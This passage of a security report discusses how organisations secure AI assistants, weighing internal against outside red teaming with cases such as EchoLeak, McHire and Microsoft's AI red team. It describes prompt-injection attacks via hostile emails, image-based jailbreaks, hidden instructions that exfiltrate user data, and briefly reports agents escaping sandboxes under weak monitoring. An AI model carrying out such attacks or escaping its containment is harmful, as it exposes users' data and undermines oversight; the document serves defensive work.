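An earlier design choice would probably have prevented EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. Gruss also blames the design, because agents process trusted and untrusted data together. Microsoft didn't need to foresee this particular attack to make that choice. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had seen similar leaks in a dozen products. Each product combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Microsoft had also been warned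 about Copilot itself. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers found a Copilot flaw in February 2024 that also began with a hostile email, although the user had to click a link, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

The safer design would have made Copilot less useful. An employee who asks for a summary of a project usually wants the client's emails included. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only on request. But when an employee requests both, the system again reads private files alongside any hidden instructions, so it also needs firm limits on where data can go. Their analysis relies on published information, and they tested none of these defences.

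Later events support the argument about design. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another Copilot flaw, which exposed login codes as well as emails. The attack required the victim to click a link, and Microsoft has fixed the flaw, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. On 3 December 2026, the team that had discovered EchoLeak published three more flaws, which also relied on prompt injection but needed no click. Microsoft had patched them between September and November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Each fix seems to have closed particular routes of attack but left the risky combination in place.

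A famous product attracts more researchers, so this record doesn't show that Copilot is worse than its rivals. Businesses could use Copilot throughout, and the researchers knew of no customers harmed by the latest flaws either, so the record also doesn't show that Microsoft was wrong to launch it. But most organisations can't copy this approach. Aim's researchers spent about three months analysing Copilot before they reported anything. Nobody is likely to do that for free for a department's own chatbot, so its operator would probably hear of a similar flaw only after a leak.

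Copilot's customers could not redesign it, but they could decide what it could access. A company that had already stopped ordinary employees from opening payroll files would have had less to lose from an attack through one employee's account.

### The case for waiting

Planning everything first has drawbacks. A threat analysis written before anybody has used the system is partly guesswork, because the planners don't yet know which tools people will want or what they will type. If half of all pilots are cancelled, half the effort spent on complete security designs for them is wasted. If an assistant would save staff 200 hours a month, a three-month delay for planning also loses the organisation 600 hours.

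Some of the evidence on software projects supports the same conclusion. Boehm and Basili favour early fixes but accept that the requirements of interactive systems often emerge from prototypes, and warn against treating every resulting change as an avoidable defect. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on the blog of the programmers' association ACCU, adds that finding mistakes early also costs money. People who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try the software.

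These are good reasons to start a pilot early, but they don't require the pilot to have access to real customers' data. Waiting is safe if the pilot can't reach anything costly. A simple test is whether the risk owner could publish everything the pilot can read and reverse everything it can do. In practice this means that:

- The pilot uses only public or invented data. Old support emails don't qualify until somebody has removed the customers' details.
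- Its accounts open nothing in the live systems, and it can't write to outsiders.
- The supplier may not train on what the testers type.
- Logging runs from the first day, since the purpose of a pilot is to learn from it.
- The accounts expire on a fixed date, so that the pilot doesn't gradually become the real service without anyone approving it.

On the booking platform, the developer could test the assistant on a copy of the database filled with imaginary customers, with every reply sent to the developer. The test would show how often the assistant misreads a request and which tools it needs. It might also show that a web form would do the job better, which would save the developer the cost of securing the assistant.

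An organisation can't learn everything from a pilot with invented data, because such data are tidier than real data and attract few attackers. It therefore has to finish all the security work before anybody connects the first real data, even if it still calls the system a pilot and the first stage of the rollout is small.

Some systems, such as an assistant that summarises medical records, are hard to test without real data. A hospital piloting such an assistant has to settle access, logging and the supplier's terms before the pilot starts. It can leave the filters and finer adjustments until the pilot has shown where they are needed.

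### Securing a system that is already live

Planning comes first for a new system, but a live one stays exposed while people plan. At the company in the budget example, every month without access limits adds €15,000 of expected loss. The order below therefore puts steps that quickly reduce harm ahead of analysis. It rests on the reasoning in this section, and nobody has tested it against other orders. If the system could ruin the organisation today, the risk owner should switch it off before starting these steps.

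1. Make an inventory. NCSC-IE recommends a record of datasets, models, prompts, software libraries and connectors, with an owner and a version history for each. For a live agent, the team should add every account it uses and test what each account can actually open, which may be more than the documentation says. A rough list after two days is enough to begin the next step.

2. Cut permissions, starting with those that could do costly or irreversible harm, such as write access to live databases or the ability to email any address. The team should also replace the login details, because somebody may have copied them. Without logs, no one can be sure which permissions the agent needs, so it helps to remove them in small groups and note how to restore each one. Before changing anything, the team should save whatever records exist, in case they contain evidence of an earlier attack.

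3. Start logging. This comes after the cuts because a log only records harm while a removed permission can prevent it. If a single setting turns logging on, the team should change it on the first day.

4. Assess the system. The team can now draw the data flow diagram and rank the remaining risks. It should also look for past leaks. Even if the agent kept no logs, the database, the mail provider and the cloud supplier may have records of unusually large queries or messages to unknown addresses. If no records exist, the risk owner should write "unknown" in the assessment and not "no incidents". If personal data did leak, lawyers need to decide whom the organisation must notify.

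5. Redesign. By this time a few weeks of logs show what the agent really uses, which is better information than the original designers had. The slow and expensive jobs belong here: separating the public and internal parts, retraining without personal data, renegotiating the contract, and sending all the agent's actions through one checkpoint. If the redesign would cost more than the system is worth, the organisation should retire it.

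## The case for and against outside security assessment

Somebody has to try to break a system before launch, and again after major changes. An organisation's own staff can do this, and under the sorting procedure described earlier they do it for any medium-risk deployment. Supporters of outside assessment say that staff will miss too much or be too lenient. Opponents say that outsiders understand the system less and produce a report that people trust too readily. Much of the published argument concerns companies that develop frontier models, the most capable models available, so parts of it don't apply to an organisation that only uses one.

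### The case for outsiders

Developers tend to test a system for the problems they had in mind when they built it. The developer of the booking assistant knows what customers usually write, and will probably test it with similar emails. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that external evaluators may not share a company's assumptions about who will use its AI and for what. The paper is about fairness, but the same assumptions can hide a security flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither developers nor deployers can identify all the critical flaws in general-purpose AI, particularly when people use it in settings that nobody considered during development.

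Staff may also have reasons to pass their own work. Anyone who reports a serious flaw a week before launch delays the project and may embarrass a colleague. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies can't credibly evaluate their own AI products for the same structural reasons that they can't audit their own financial statements. The paper promotes an evaluation method that relies on independent professionals, so its authors have an interest in this conclusion.

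The comparison with accounting is only partly right. False accounts can benefit a company at its investors' expense, whereas a hidden flaw in a company's assistant often harms the company itself, so its managers have good reason to want it found. But the project team may care more about the launch date than the managers do, and some of the harm falls on customers.

A more practical reason to use outsiders is that few organisations employ anyone who attacks AI systems for a living, and one that runs a single chatbot might need such a person for two weeks a year. Outsiders can also supply knowledge of a particular field. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company's external testers contributed knowledge of law, medicine and regional politics.

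Finally, customers and regulators give self-assessment less weight. A customer who can't inspect the booking platform can't tell a careful internal test from a careless one, so an outsider's report gives them more evidence. The next section covers laws that require outside assessment.

Longpre and colleagues distinguish between in-house, contracted and independent evaluation. They claim that independent evaluation has advantages over the other two, including a much larger pool of researchers, freedom from conflicts of interest, and a quick response to new problems. Hiring a testing firm is contracted evaluation, which gives an organisation new skills and a fresh view of the system, but from a small team that it chose and pays. To get the benefits of independent evaluation, the organisation has to let strangers report flaws, for example through a bug bounty or a published address for security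 reports.

### Arguments that come from frontier models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the same claims by different methods. They can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

All three uses also apply to ordinary deployments. On the booking platform, an outsider could rerun the developer's tests, attack the assistant in new ways, or design a test of the payment system. The Forum says repeating tests often reveals small but important problems, such as mistakes in how the original team ran them or results that change with slight changes in wording. Either problem could easily affect a developer's count of four failures in 200 attacks.

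The Forum also insists that outside assessments complement internal safety work and don't replace it. Its members are the companies that outsiders would assess, so their position is unsurprising. The point still holds for smaller organisations, because an outsider who visits for two weeks can't maintain an inventory of accounts or notice later changes to tools.

Other parts of the frontier debate matter little for deployment. For example, the Forum wants biologists to check whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon, but a department whose chatbot answers questions about benefits does not need that check.

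The dispute over access applies only partly to organisations that deploy a supplier's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluators get only black-box access, so they can send text to the model and read its answers but can't look inside it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that this kind of testing misses risks. A deploying organisation usually can't show testers the inside of the model either, but it can show them its own accounts, tools, permissions and logs, which cover most of the path an email takes through the booking assistant.

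Frontier developers have begun to try giving outside assessors deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. In one case, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The paper argues that weak monitoring and containment had let agents escape their sandboxes before those systems received meaningful independent scrutiny. A deploying organisation can do something similar more cheaply by giving a tester the data flow diagram, read access to the configuration, and an hour with the person who built the system.

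### McHire and the password 123456

In June 2025, researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found flaws in McHire, a recruitment platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, according to Carroll's account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. The researchers took an interest after reading complaints on Reddit that the bot gave nonsensical answers.

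They applied for a job and tried prompt injection, which failed because Olivia seemed limited to preset replies. They then noticed a small link for Paradox staff on the login page for restaurant owners. They entered 123456 as both username and password and gained administrator access to a test restaurant.

From there they looked at how the site fetched their own test application. The request contained an applicant number of about 64 million. When they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's details, because it didn't check whether the user was allowed to see that record. The whole review took a few hours.

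Carroll and Curry say the flaws exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. But Paradox.ai says in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records contained no personal information, and that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained candidates' details. The company also says that nobody else had used the account since 2019.

The Paradox.ai case is strong evidence for outside scrutiny. The company admits that none of its penetration tests had found the problem. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company ran these tests annually and announced in February 2019 that it had passed two security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Paradox.ai's explanation was that in 2019 it didn't hold its contractors to its internal security standards. McDonald's called the vulnerability "unacceptable", according to Fox News.

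The case for hiring outsiders is weaker, because hired testers may have missed what two independent researchers, Carroll and Curry, found at Paradox.ai. The company doesn't say who ran its penetration tests, but companies often pay outside firms for them. Nobody had given Carroll and Curry a list of systems to test, and they followed whatever looked odd. This supports accepting reports from strangers, which Paradox.ai made difficult at the time. The researchers found no public contact for security reports, so they emailed random people. The login stopped working an hour and 45 minutes after they sent their report, and Paradox.ai later added a security address and a bug bounty.

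Neither flaw involved the model. A specialist in manipulating chatbots might have tested Olivia for a week, correctly reported that it resisted prompt injection, and still missed both flaws. An inventory of accounts would probably have revealed the unused login without outside help, but someone would have had to test the system to find the missing check on applicant numbers.

### What a strong internal team can do

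Microsoft's AI red team shows how much an organisation can do with its own staff. Microsoft set up the team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. This is the team's own account, and the team has no way to count the flaws it missed.

The team found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they put the same instructions on an image. In another operation, the testers prompted the system in a less common language to find the names of internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They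 wrote these injections by hand.

They also looked for ordinary flaws. An AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that made the server send requests to internal systems. The service updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. As with McHire, someone who tested only the model would have missed this flaw.

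Microsoft's red team only looks for risks and leaves the product teams to fix them. This gives it some independence from those teams, even though they all work for the same company. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a similar arrangement, in which internal assessors use their own methods and are sufficiently separate from the teams that do the regular testing. A large organisation can therefore sometimes use its own staff as testers, provided they are independent of the project.

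Microsoft's internal testing team is strong, but it still needed outside help and scrutiny. In several operations, it called in subject experts to judge answers on topics that neither its members nor a language model could assess. It is also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. Outsiders found EchoLeak, though this doesn't mean that Microsoft's testers did poor work, since no team finds everything.

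A company needs a steady supply of AI products to keep an in-house team like Microsoft's busy, so that example mainly weakens the case for hiring outsiders at large organisations. A solo developer has no colleagues to review the system, and so has the most to gain from an outside view but the least money to pay for it. A medium-sized department could ask a security specialist from another team to assess the system, since that person would at least have no stake in the launch date.

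### Do outsiders know enough?

The SecurityWeek column *Red Teaming AI* argues that testers need a deep understanding of the system they attack. Outsiders have to gain that understanding during the test. If they spend four days of a ten-day test learning the system, only six remain for attacks, and the next firm has to start learning it again.

Testers can also be too familiar with a system. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, drew on interviews with 26 people. Practitioners said that testers who know too little about a system don't know where to look, while those who know it well become complacent and concentrate on known kinds of failure. The study also distinguishes the independence of an auditor, who should have no conflict of interest with the client,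 from that of a red team, which should want to improve the client's organisation but be free to reach its own conclusions.

How much inside knowledge a tester needs depends on the flaw. Carroll and Curry began with no inside information about McHire and needed only a few hours, because weak passwords and missing permission checks look much the same everywhere. An outsider would struggle more to notice that the booking assistant had approved a refund that the platform's rules forbid. Staff can test for that more easily, or at least write down the rules for the outsider.

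Some of the difficulty with outside assessment comes from how clients organise the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports that frontier developers have limited evaluators' access and demanded results on extremely short deadlines. A tester who gets two days and no documentation will learn little about any system, but that is more the fault of the client than of outside assessment.

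### Can the buyer trust a clean report?

Many testers have little experience with AI. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that large vendors outsource red teaming to firms that recruit people with only generic expertise, and asked why anyone should believe the results. This was one person's complaint in November 2023, when the field was very new. Other interviewees wanted more doctors and other subject experts among the testers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) offers broader evidence, citing surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards and tools. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that external methods vary in quality.

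The Indian Express reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others find software flaws, said security testing of AI models was a bit like the blind leading the blind. The article is about frontier models and the testing firm Irregular, whose misconfigured tests let several of them break into outside organisations. An ordinary deployment is easier to test because much of the work is checking accounts and permissions, which testers have done for decades.

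A buyer who can't judge quality has trouble interpreting a clean report. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the system has a serious flaw, and the test would find such a flaw with probability $d$. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is there anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability $p$ of a serious flaw is 30%. If a good test, which would detect the flaw 60% of the time, finds nothing serious, the probability falls to about 15%. After the same result from a poor test, which would detect it 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 26%. A buyer who can't tell the tests apart doesn't know which figure applies. A report with findings is easier to use, because the organisation's own staff can try to reproduce them.

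This is also why a clean report shouldn't replace thinking. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but achieve little. They still consider it valuable as one tool among several. Certificates can mislead in the same way, as Paradox.ai's customers learned. The fault lies partly with readers who assume there is nothing to find because the testers found nothing, and they could make the same mistake with an internal report.

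### Who pays the tester

A firm that depends on repeat business may hesitate to tell a client to cancel a launch. The evidence comes mostly from frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that such conditions can also favour fast, quantitative tests over slower investigations. It compares the problem to well-documented conflicts of interest in financial auditing.

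In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Access and independence are therefore separate problems, and more access can reduce independence because a company can withdraw that access from evaluators whose conclusions it dislikes.

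Contractors' dependence on the organisation is not by itself a reason to prefer internal testing, because employees depend on it even more. But readers expect an internal report to be biased, while they may take an outside one at face value. This matters less if the organisation wants to find flaws for its own use, because a tester who hides them is providing a bad service and the two sides' interests mostly agree. It matters more if the organisation wants a document to show customers, because both it and the tester then benefit from a clean result.

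Researchers have proposed remedies that include pooled funding, rotating assessors and a legal right to publish critical findings. Most of these need a regulator or an industry agreement, but a single organisation can change testers every few years and have the risk owner, rather than the project manager, hire them. New testers also bring different ways of thinking, though each new firm has to learn the system.

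### Changes after the test and exposure during it

A test result describes the system as it was when the testers attacked it. Companies constantly update models and prompts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that frontier developers often do so without giving outsiders renewed access. Tests by Pirch and colleagues showed that changing the model alone can sharply alter how many attacks succeed, so an old result can greatly overstate or understate how vulnerable the system is now.

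Internal tests go out of date just as quickly. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teams only major releases, because a full exercise for every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments. But internal staff are available the next day.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) offers a partial solution. Testers first explore the system freely to find attacks that work. Staff then turn some of these attacks into repeatable tests and run them after later changes, so an outsider's assessment can remain useful for months. But repeating old attacks won't reveal new ones that become possible when the agent gains a tool.

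Giving outsiders access can also expose customers' data. The organisation can avoid much of this risk by having them test a copy of the system filled with invented records. On the booking platform, this copy would be enough to test whether a hostile email can make the assistant reveal another customer's booking.

A copy of the system may not contain the flaw, though. If Paradox.ai had built a clean copy of McHire with new accounts, it would probably not have included the forgotten test account. Some checks therefore have to run on the live system, where testers can limit the exposure by stopping once they have shown that a record is accessible. Carroll and Curry had to view a few real people's details to demonstrate the flaw, but a hired tester could have used two dummy applicants that the company created.

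### Measuring what outsiders add

The main practical question is whether outsiders find flaws that staff would have missed. Research on code scanning offers indirect evidence. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by the security company Snyk, reports that AI agents reliably found familiar flaws, such as passwords written into the code, but were weaker on problems such as missing limits on resources. It concludes that AI agents and conventional scanners catch different failures. Snyk is a vendor and measured the agents against findings from its own scanner, which makes it hard to rank the two methods. The result still suggests that a second method is more useful when it differs from the first, so an outside firm that repeats the same tests with the same tools would add less.

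There is also evidence that outside reports lead to repairs. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software which found that third-party disclosure improved security and greatly sped up the release of patches. AI flaws may be harder to handle. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the forms asked for very different information, and some researchers didn't know that the channels existed.

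An organisation can measure the overlap between inside and outside testing for itself. Staff test first and keep their findings secret while the outsiders test the same version. If staff find $n_1$ flaws, outsiders find $n_2$, and $m$ flaws appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total number is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If outside specialists look for flaws independently of the staff, the share of the staff's findings that they also find indicates what share of all flaws they can find. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

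Suppose staff find 20 flaws and outsiders find 15. If 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The two teams have found 25, so about five remain. If only three are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, the teams have found 32, and about 68 remain. In the second case, the outsiders found 12 flaws that staff had missed instead of five, and the organisation also learned that its system has many more flaws than either list suggested.

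The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two teams work independently. But both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also counts a misspelt warning the same as an exposed table of customer data, so the organisation should count serious flaws separately. If both teams found fewer than about five of the same flaws, the estimate is too unstable to be more than a general warning.

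Keeping known vulnerabilities from outside testers also wastes money, because the testers spend paid time rediscovering them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends disclosing them to avoid this. A compromise is to withhold them for the first few days and then share them.

### Automated testing as a cheaper substitute

Automated tools can now do much of what a tester does by hand. Microsoft's team built an open-source program called PyRIT that produces variations of hostile prompts, runs attacks and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it helped them move from fully manual red teaming to red teaming with automated support. SecurityWeek's columnist also mentions Promptfoo, which is open source, and several paid platforms.

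Automation is particularly useful because a model doesn't always respond the same way. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, a person who tries it ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, while a program that tries it 300 times has a 95% chance. No outside firm can run that many attempts by hand at a reasonable price.

Programs can also carry out longer attacks on ordinary networks. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to attack networks of several machines. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reached at least one of its goals in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best earlier system succeeded in three with the same model. The improvement therefore came from the software around the model. The tests used laboratory networks, not AI deployments, and Incalmo obtained at least half of the target assets in only 21 of them. But newer models are much better at attacking,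 and The Indian Express writes that the technology has surpassed even the best human hackers.

Automated testing tools weaken the argument that organisations need outside specialists because security skills are scarce. An organisation that would once have hired an expert to try a few hundred known prompt injections can now run them itself every night. It should do so anyway, since attackers can use the same tools.

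The arguments about blind spots and incentives hold up better, because somebody still decides which parts of the system the program attacks and what counts as a failure. On the booking platform, a tool that reads only the assistant's replies wouldn't detect the Telegram app sending customer data to an attacker's server while fetching an image. A developer could tell the tool to watch for that route only after thinking of it. A team under pressure can also exclude an awkward test from the program or decide that its results don't matter.

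Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that people were still needed to choose which risks to examine, design attacks on whole systems and judge answers in specialised fields. AI systems have since taken over some of the work of designing attacks, and an organisation shouldn't assume that the rest will always need a person. The need for independence is likely to last longer, because it depends on who controls the test rather than who has the skill to run it.

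Cheaper automation therefore lets staff run the known attacks themselves, so it makes more sense to hire outsiders to examine the design, try unusual combinations of steps, and check whether the automated tests cover the right things. The outsiders may use AI tools for all of this. A firm that charges several weeks' fees to run an open-source tool is charging for work the client could do itself.

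### Which objections would remain with a good tester

Some objections to outside assessment apply only to bad assessment. Complaints about inexperience, and most complaints about payment, don't apply to a tester who is competent, honest and well briefed, although customers who read the report still have to take the tester's honesty on trust. Even a good tester's results go out of date quickly, but so do those of any occasional test, whoever runs it. A buyer can also misread a clean report from an excellent tester, so the report should state what the tester tried and what was out of scope.

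Even if good testers exist, a buyer who can't recognise them may hire a bad one. This is a serious problem for organisations without any security staff. They may get more from a narrow task that they can check than from a general verdict on the system's security. For example, they could ask an outsider to prove that one customer's account can read another's bookings.

Two objections apply to any outside assessment. The first is that outsiders working on a live system may see data they would otherwise never have seen. Dummy accounts and access limits reduce this exposure but rarely eliminate it. The second is that even the best tester needs time to learn the system, and the client pays for that time. Four days of learning take up 40% of a ten-day test but only 10% of a forty-day one, so this cost is hardest on the small organisations that have nobody else to ask.

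## Deciding when to bring in outside specialists

An outside test can be worth its price on one deployment and a waste of money on another, and the timing matters as much as the choice of firm. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does a law, contract or insurer require an outside test?
2. Does the deployment combine public exposure, sensitive data and the power to act?
3. Does the organisation lack the skill or the independence to test the system itself?
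4. Could any finding still change the design or the launch?

If the answer to question 1 is yes, the organisation has to hire someone, and the other questions only help it decide how much to test and when.

If nothing requires a test, the organisation can use question 2 to estimate roughly how much harm a flaw could do. Public exposure means outsiders can get text to the model by themselves. The booking assistant has all three features, so there is a strong case for having somebody test it thoroughly. If a deployment has two, the organisation should estimate what a test would be worth. If it has one or none, the organisation's own checks will usually be enough.

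Question 3 decides whether that somebody has to come from outside or could be, for instance, a security specialist from another department.

If the answer to question 4 is no, the organisation should either move the test to a date when it could act on the result or not buy it. No agency has issued these questions, and nobody has checked them against real incidents.

### What the law requires now

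The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The new dates apply to deployers as well as providers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out.

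Even after those dates, many high-risk systems won't need an outside assessor. The duty to assess a system falls on its provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the routes for Annex III:

- Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have designated for this work. Providers can assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or its common specifications.
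- For every other use in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system and no notified body takes part.

AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment rules, which sometimes require an outside assessor. In 2026, the European Union added that having a high-risk AI safety component in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to choose an outside assessment.

A company that buys a tool for ranking job applicants therefore can't rely on the Act to ensure that an outsider has assessed it. When a notified body does take part, it assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation, which is different from a penetration test.

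A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using it. A deployer that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Financial firms already have stricter duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called DORA, covers their computer systems in general, including an AI agent that supports a critical function. *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, describes two levels of testing.

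At the first level, all firms in scope run a testing programme. They test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year, and test again after larger changes and incidents. The testers can be employees if they are independent and have no conflict of interest.

The second level is threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. Only selected firms, which the regulator notifies, have to do this, generally every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the selection criteria, which include a firm's importance to the financial system. Significant banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only outside testers. Other selected firms may use their own staff but must hire outside testers for every third test.

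A firm that tests once every three years could go nine years between outside tests. Supervisors can ask for more frequent tests, according to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), a copy of the relevant article. A recital on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman adds two safeguards. The supervisor must approve the use of internal testers, and the supplier of threat intelligence, which researches who might attack the firm and how, must be external even for an internal test.

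The US NIST catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes independent assessors and penetration testers. NIST's baselines for federal systems include the assessors where a failure would have moderate or high impact, and the penetration testers only where the impact would be high. For most other organisations, both are optional. Independent assessors don't have to be external, since NIST accepts assessors from elsewhere in the same organisation. Recent US state audit laws, such as Illinois SB 315, address large frontier developers.

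Most deployers are not legally required to hire an outside tester. They should still check their contracts and insurance policies, because a large customer may ask for a yearly penetration test.

### Four moments to call someone in

An organisation can bring in specialists at four points. The costs in this table are judgements, not measurements:

| Moment | What specialists can find | What it costs to act on | Who suits the job |
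|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Accounts with too much access, public and private data in one store, actions that nobody can reverse | Hours or days, mostly to change plans | A security architect who has designed systems with agents |
| Before launch | Missing permission checks, forgotten accounts, hidden instructions that lead to a harmful action | Days or weeks of repairs, and perhaps a delay | Penetration testers, with someone who has attacked AI agents |
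| After a major change | New routes of attack, and old controls that no longer work | Little if the team can return to the old version, otherwise repairs to a live system | The previous testers, or staff who rerun their attacks |
| After an incident | How the attacker got in, what they took, whether they still have access | Usually the most, since the harm has begun and customers may need to be told | Incident investigators who know how to preserve evidence |

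A design review is the easiest of the four to act on, because changing a diagram takes very little work. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum says outside reviews of how frontier models are tested are most valuable while the test design can still change. It also warns that documents show what a developer intended, which may differ from what is running. For example, a reviewer would not have found the forgotten McHire account on a diagram.

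A test before launch can find such things because the system exists by then. The Forum considers open-ended outside tests most useful on a version that represents what people will use, so testers need a nearly finished system. NCSC-IE has outsiders attack the Irish chatbot during development, before the first group of caseworkers tries it, which leaves time for repairs.

Good testers may also be hard to book. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously. Ordinary penetration testers are much easier to find, but those who have also attacked AI agents may have a waiting list. The organisation should therefore look for testers while it is still building the system.

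After a change, staff can usually rerun old tests themselves. Outside testers are worth considering again when the change alters the answer to question 2, for example when an internal tool opens to the public or a chatbot gains the power to issue refunds. The previous testers can start attacking sooner than a new firm, but a new firm is a better choice if the previous one has found less in each round of testing.

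After an incident, the investigation has to come before any red teaming. Red teamers who attack a compromised system fill its logs with their own traffic, which investigators then have to separate from the intruder's. Once the organisation has repaired the system, a short test can check the repair. It helps to choose the investigators before an incident, because a company that is losing customer data has no time to compare quotes.

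Scheduled tests will still miss some attacks. The Forum accepts that the most dangerous ones may be discovered only after release, when many different people probe the system. NCSC-IE therefore gives outside researchers a way to report problems with the chatbot. Publishing an address for these reports takes little effort, but somebody has to read them.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth money only if it leads to a repair that prevents a larger loss. Let $p$ be the chance that the system has a serious flaw that nobody knows about, and $d$ the chance that the test finds it. If the flaw stays, attackers exploit it with probability $e$ and the organisation loses $L$. The repair costs $F$. The expected value of the test is then

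$$V = p\,d\,\max(0,\; eL - F)$$

The last part is zero when the repair costs more than the loss it would prevent, because the organisation would then leave the flaw alone.

All the figures in this example are invented. A system has a 30% chance of a serious unknown flaw, and the test would find it 60% of the time. There is a 50% chance that attackers exploit an unrepaired flaw, which would cost €800,000. The repair costs €30,000. The test is worth

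$$0.30 \times 0.60 \times (0.50 \times 800{,}000 - 30{,}000) = 66{,}600$$

At a price of €60,000, the organisation comes out €6,600 ahead on average. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Figure that changes | Value of the test | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|
| None | €66,600 | €6,600 |
| The chance of a serious flaw is 10% | €22,200 | −€37,800 |
| The test finds the flaw only 20% of the time | €22,200 | −€37,800 |
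| The worst loss is €50,000 | €0 | −€60,000 |

In the last row, the repair costs €30,000 and would prevent an expected loss of only €25,000. The organisation wouldn't pay for the repair, so on these terms the test is worth nothing to it, however skilled the testers are.

The first row only weakly supports buying the test. The test breaks even when the chance of a serious flaw is 27%, and nobody can tell a 27% chance from a 30% one. An organisation with these figures should treat the decision as too close to call and try to get a better deal, perhaps by narrowing the test to the parts where a flaw would do the most harm.

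Testing in-house first also lowers the value of an outside test. Suppose staff run a test that would find the flaw 60% of the time, and it finds nothing. By the earlier formula for clean reports, the chance that a flaw remains is about 15%, so the outside test is worth about €32,500. If the staff are less skilled and would find it only 20% of the time, the outside test is still worth about €56,700, which is why question 3 is about skill. Both values assume that outsiders are as likely as before to find a flaw that staff missed.

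The formula leaves out a good deal. Several omissions make a test look less valuable than it is:

- A real system may have more than one flaw, and a single test can find several.
- $L$ leaves out harm to customers that the organisation doesn't have to pay for.
- Average losses understate the danger to a firm that one bad leak would bankrupt.
- A report can help win a customer even if it finds nothing.

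Other omissions make the test look more worthwhile, because staff spend time preparing for it and checking false alarms, and a repair may not fully work.

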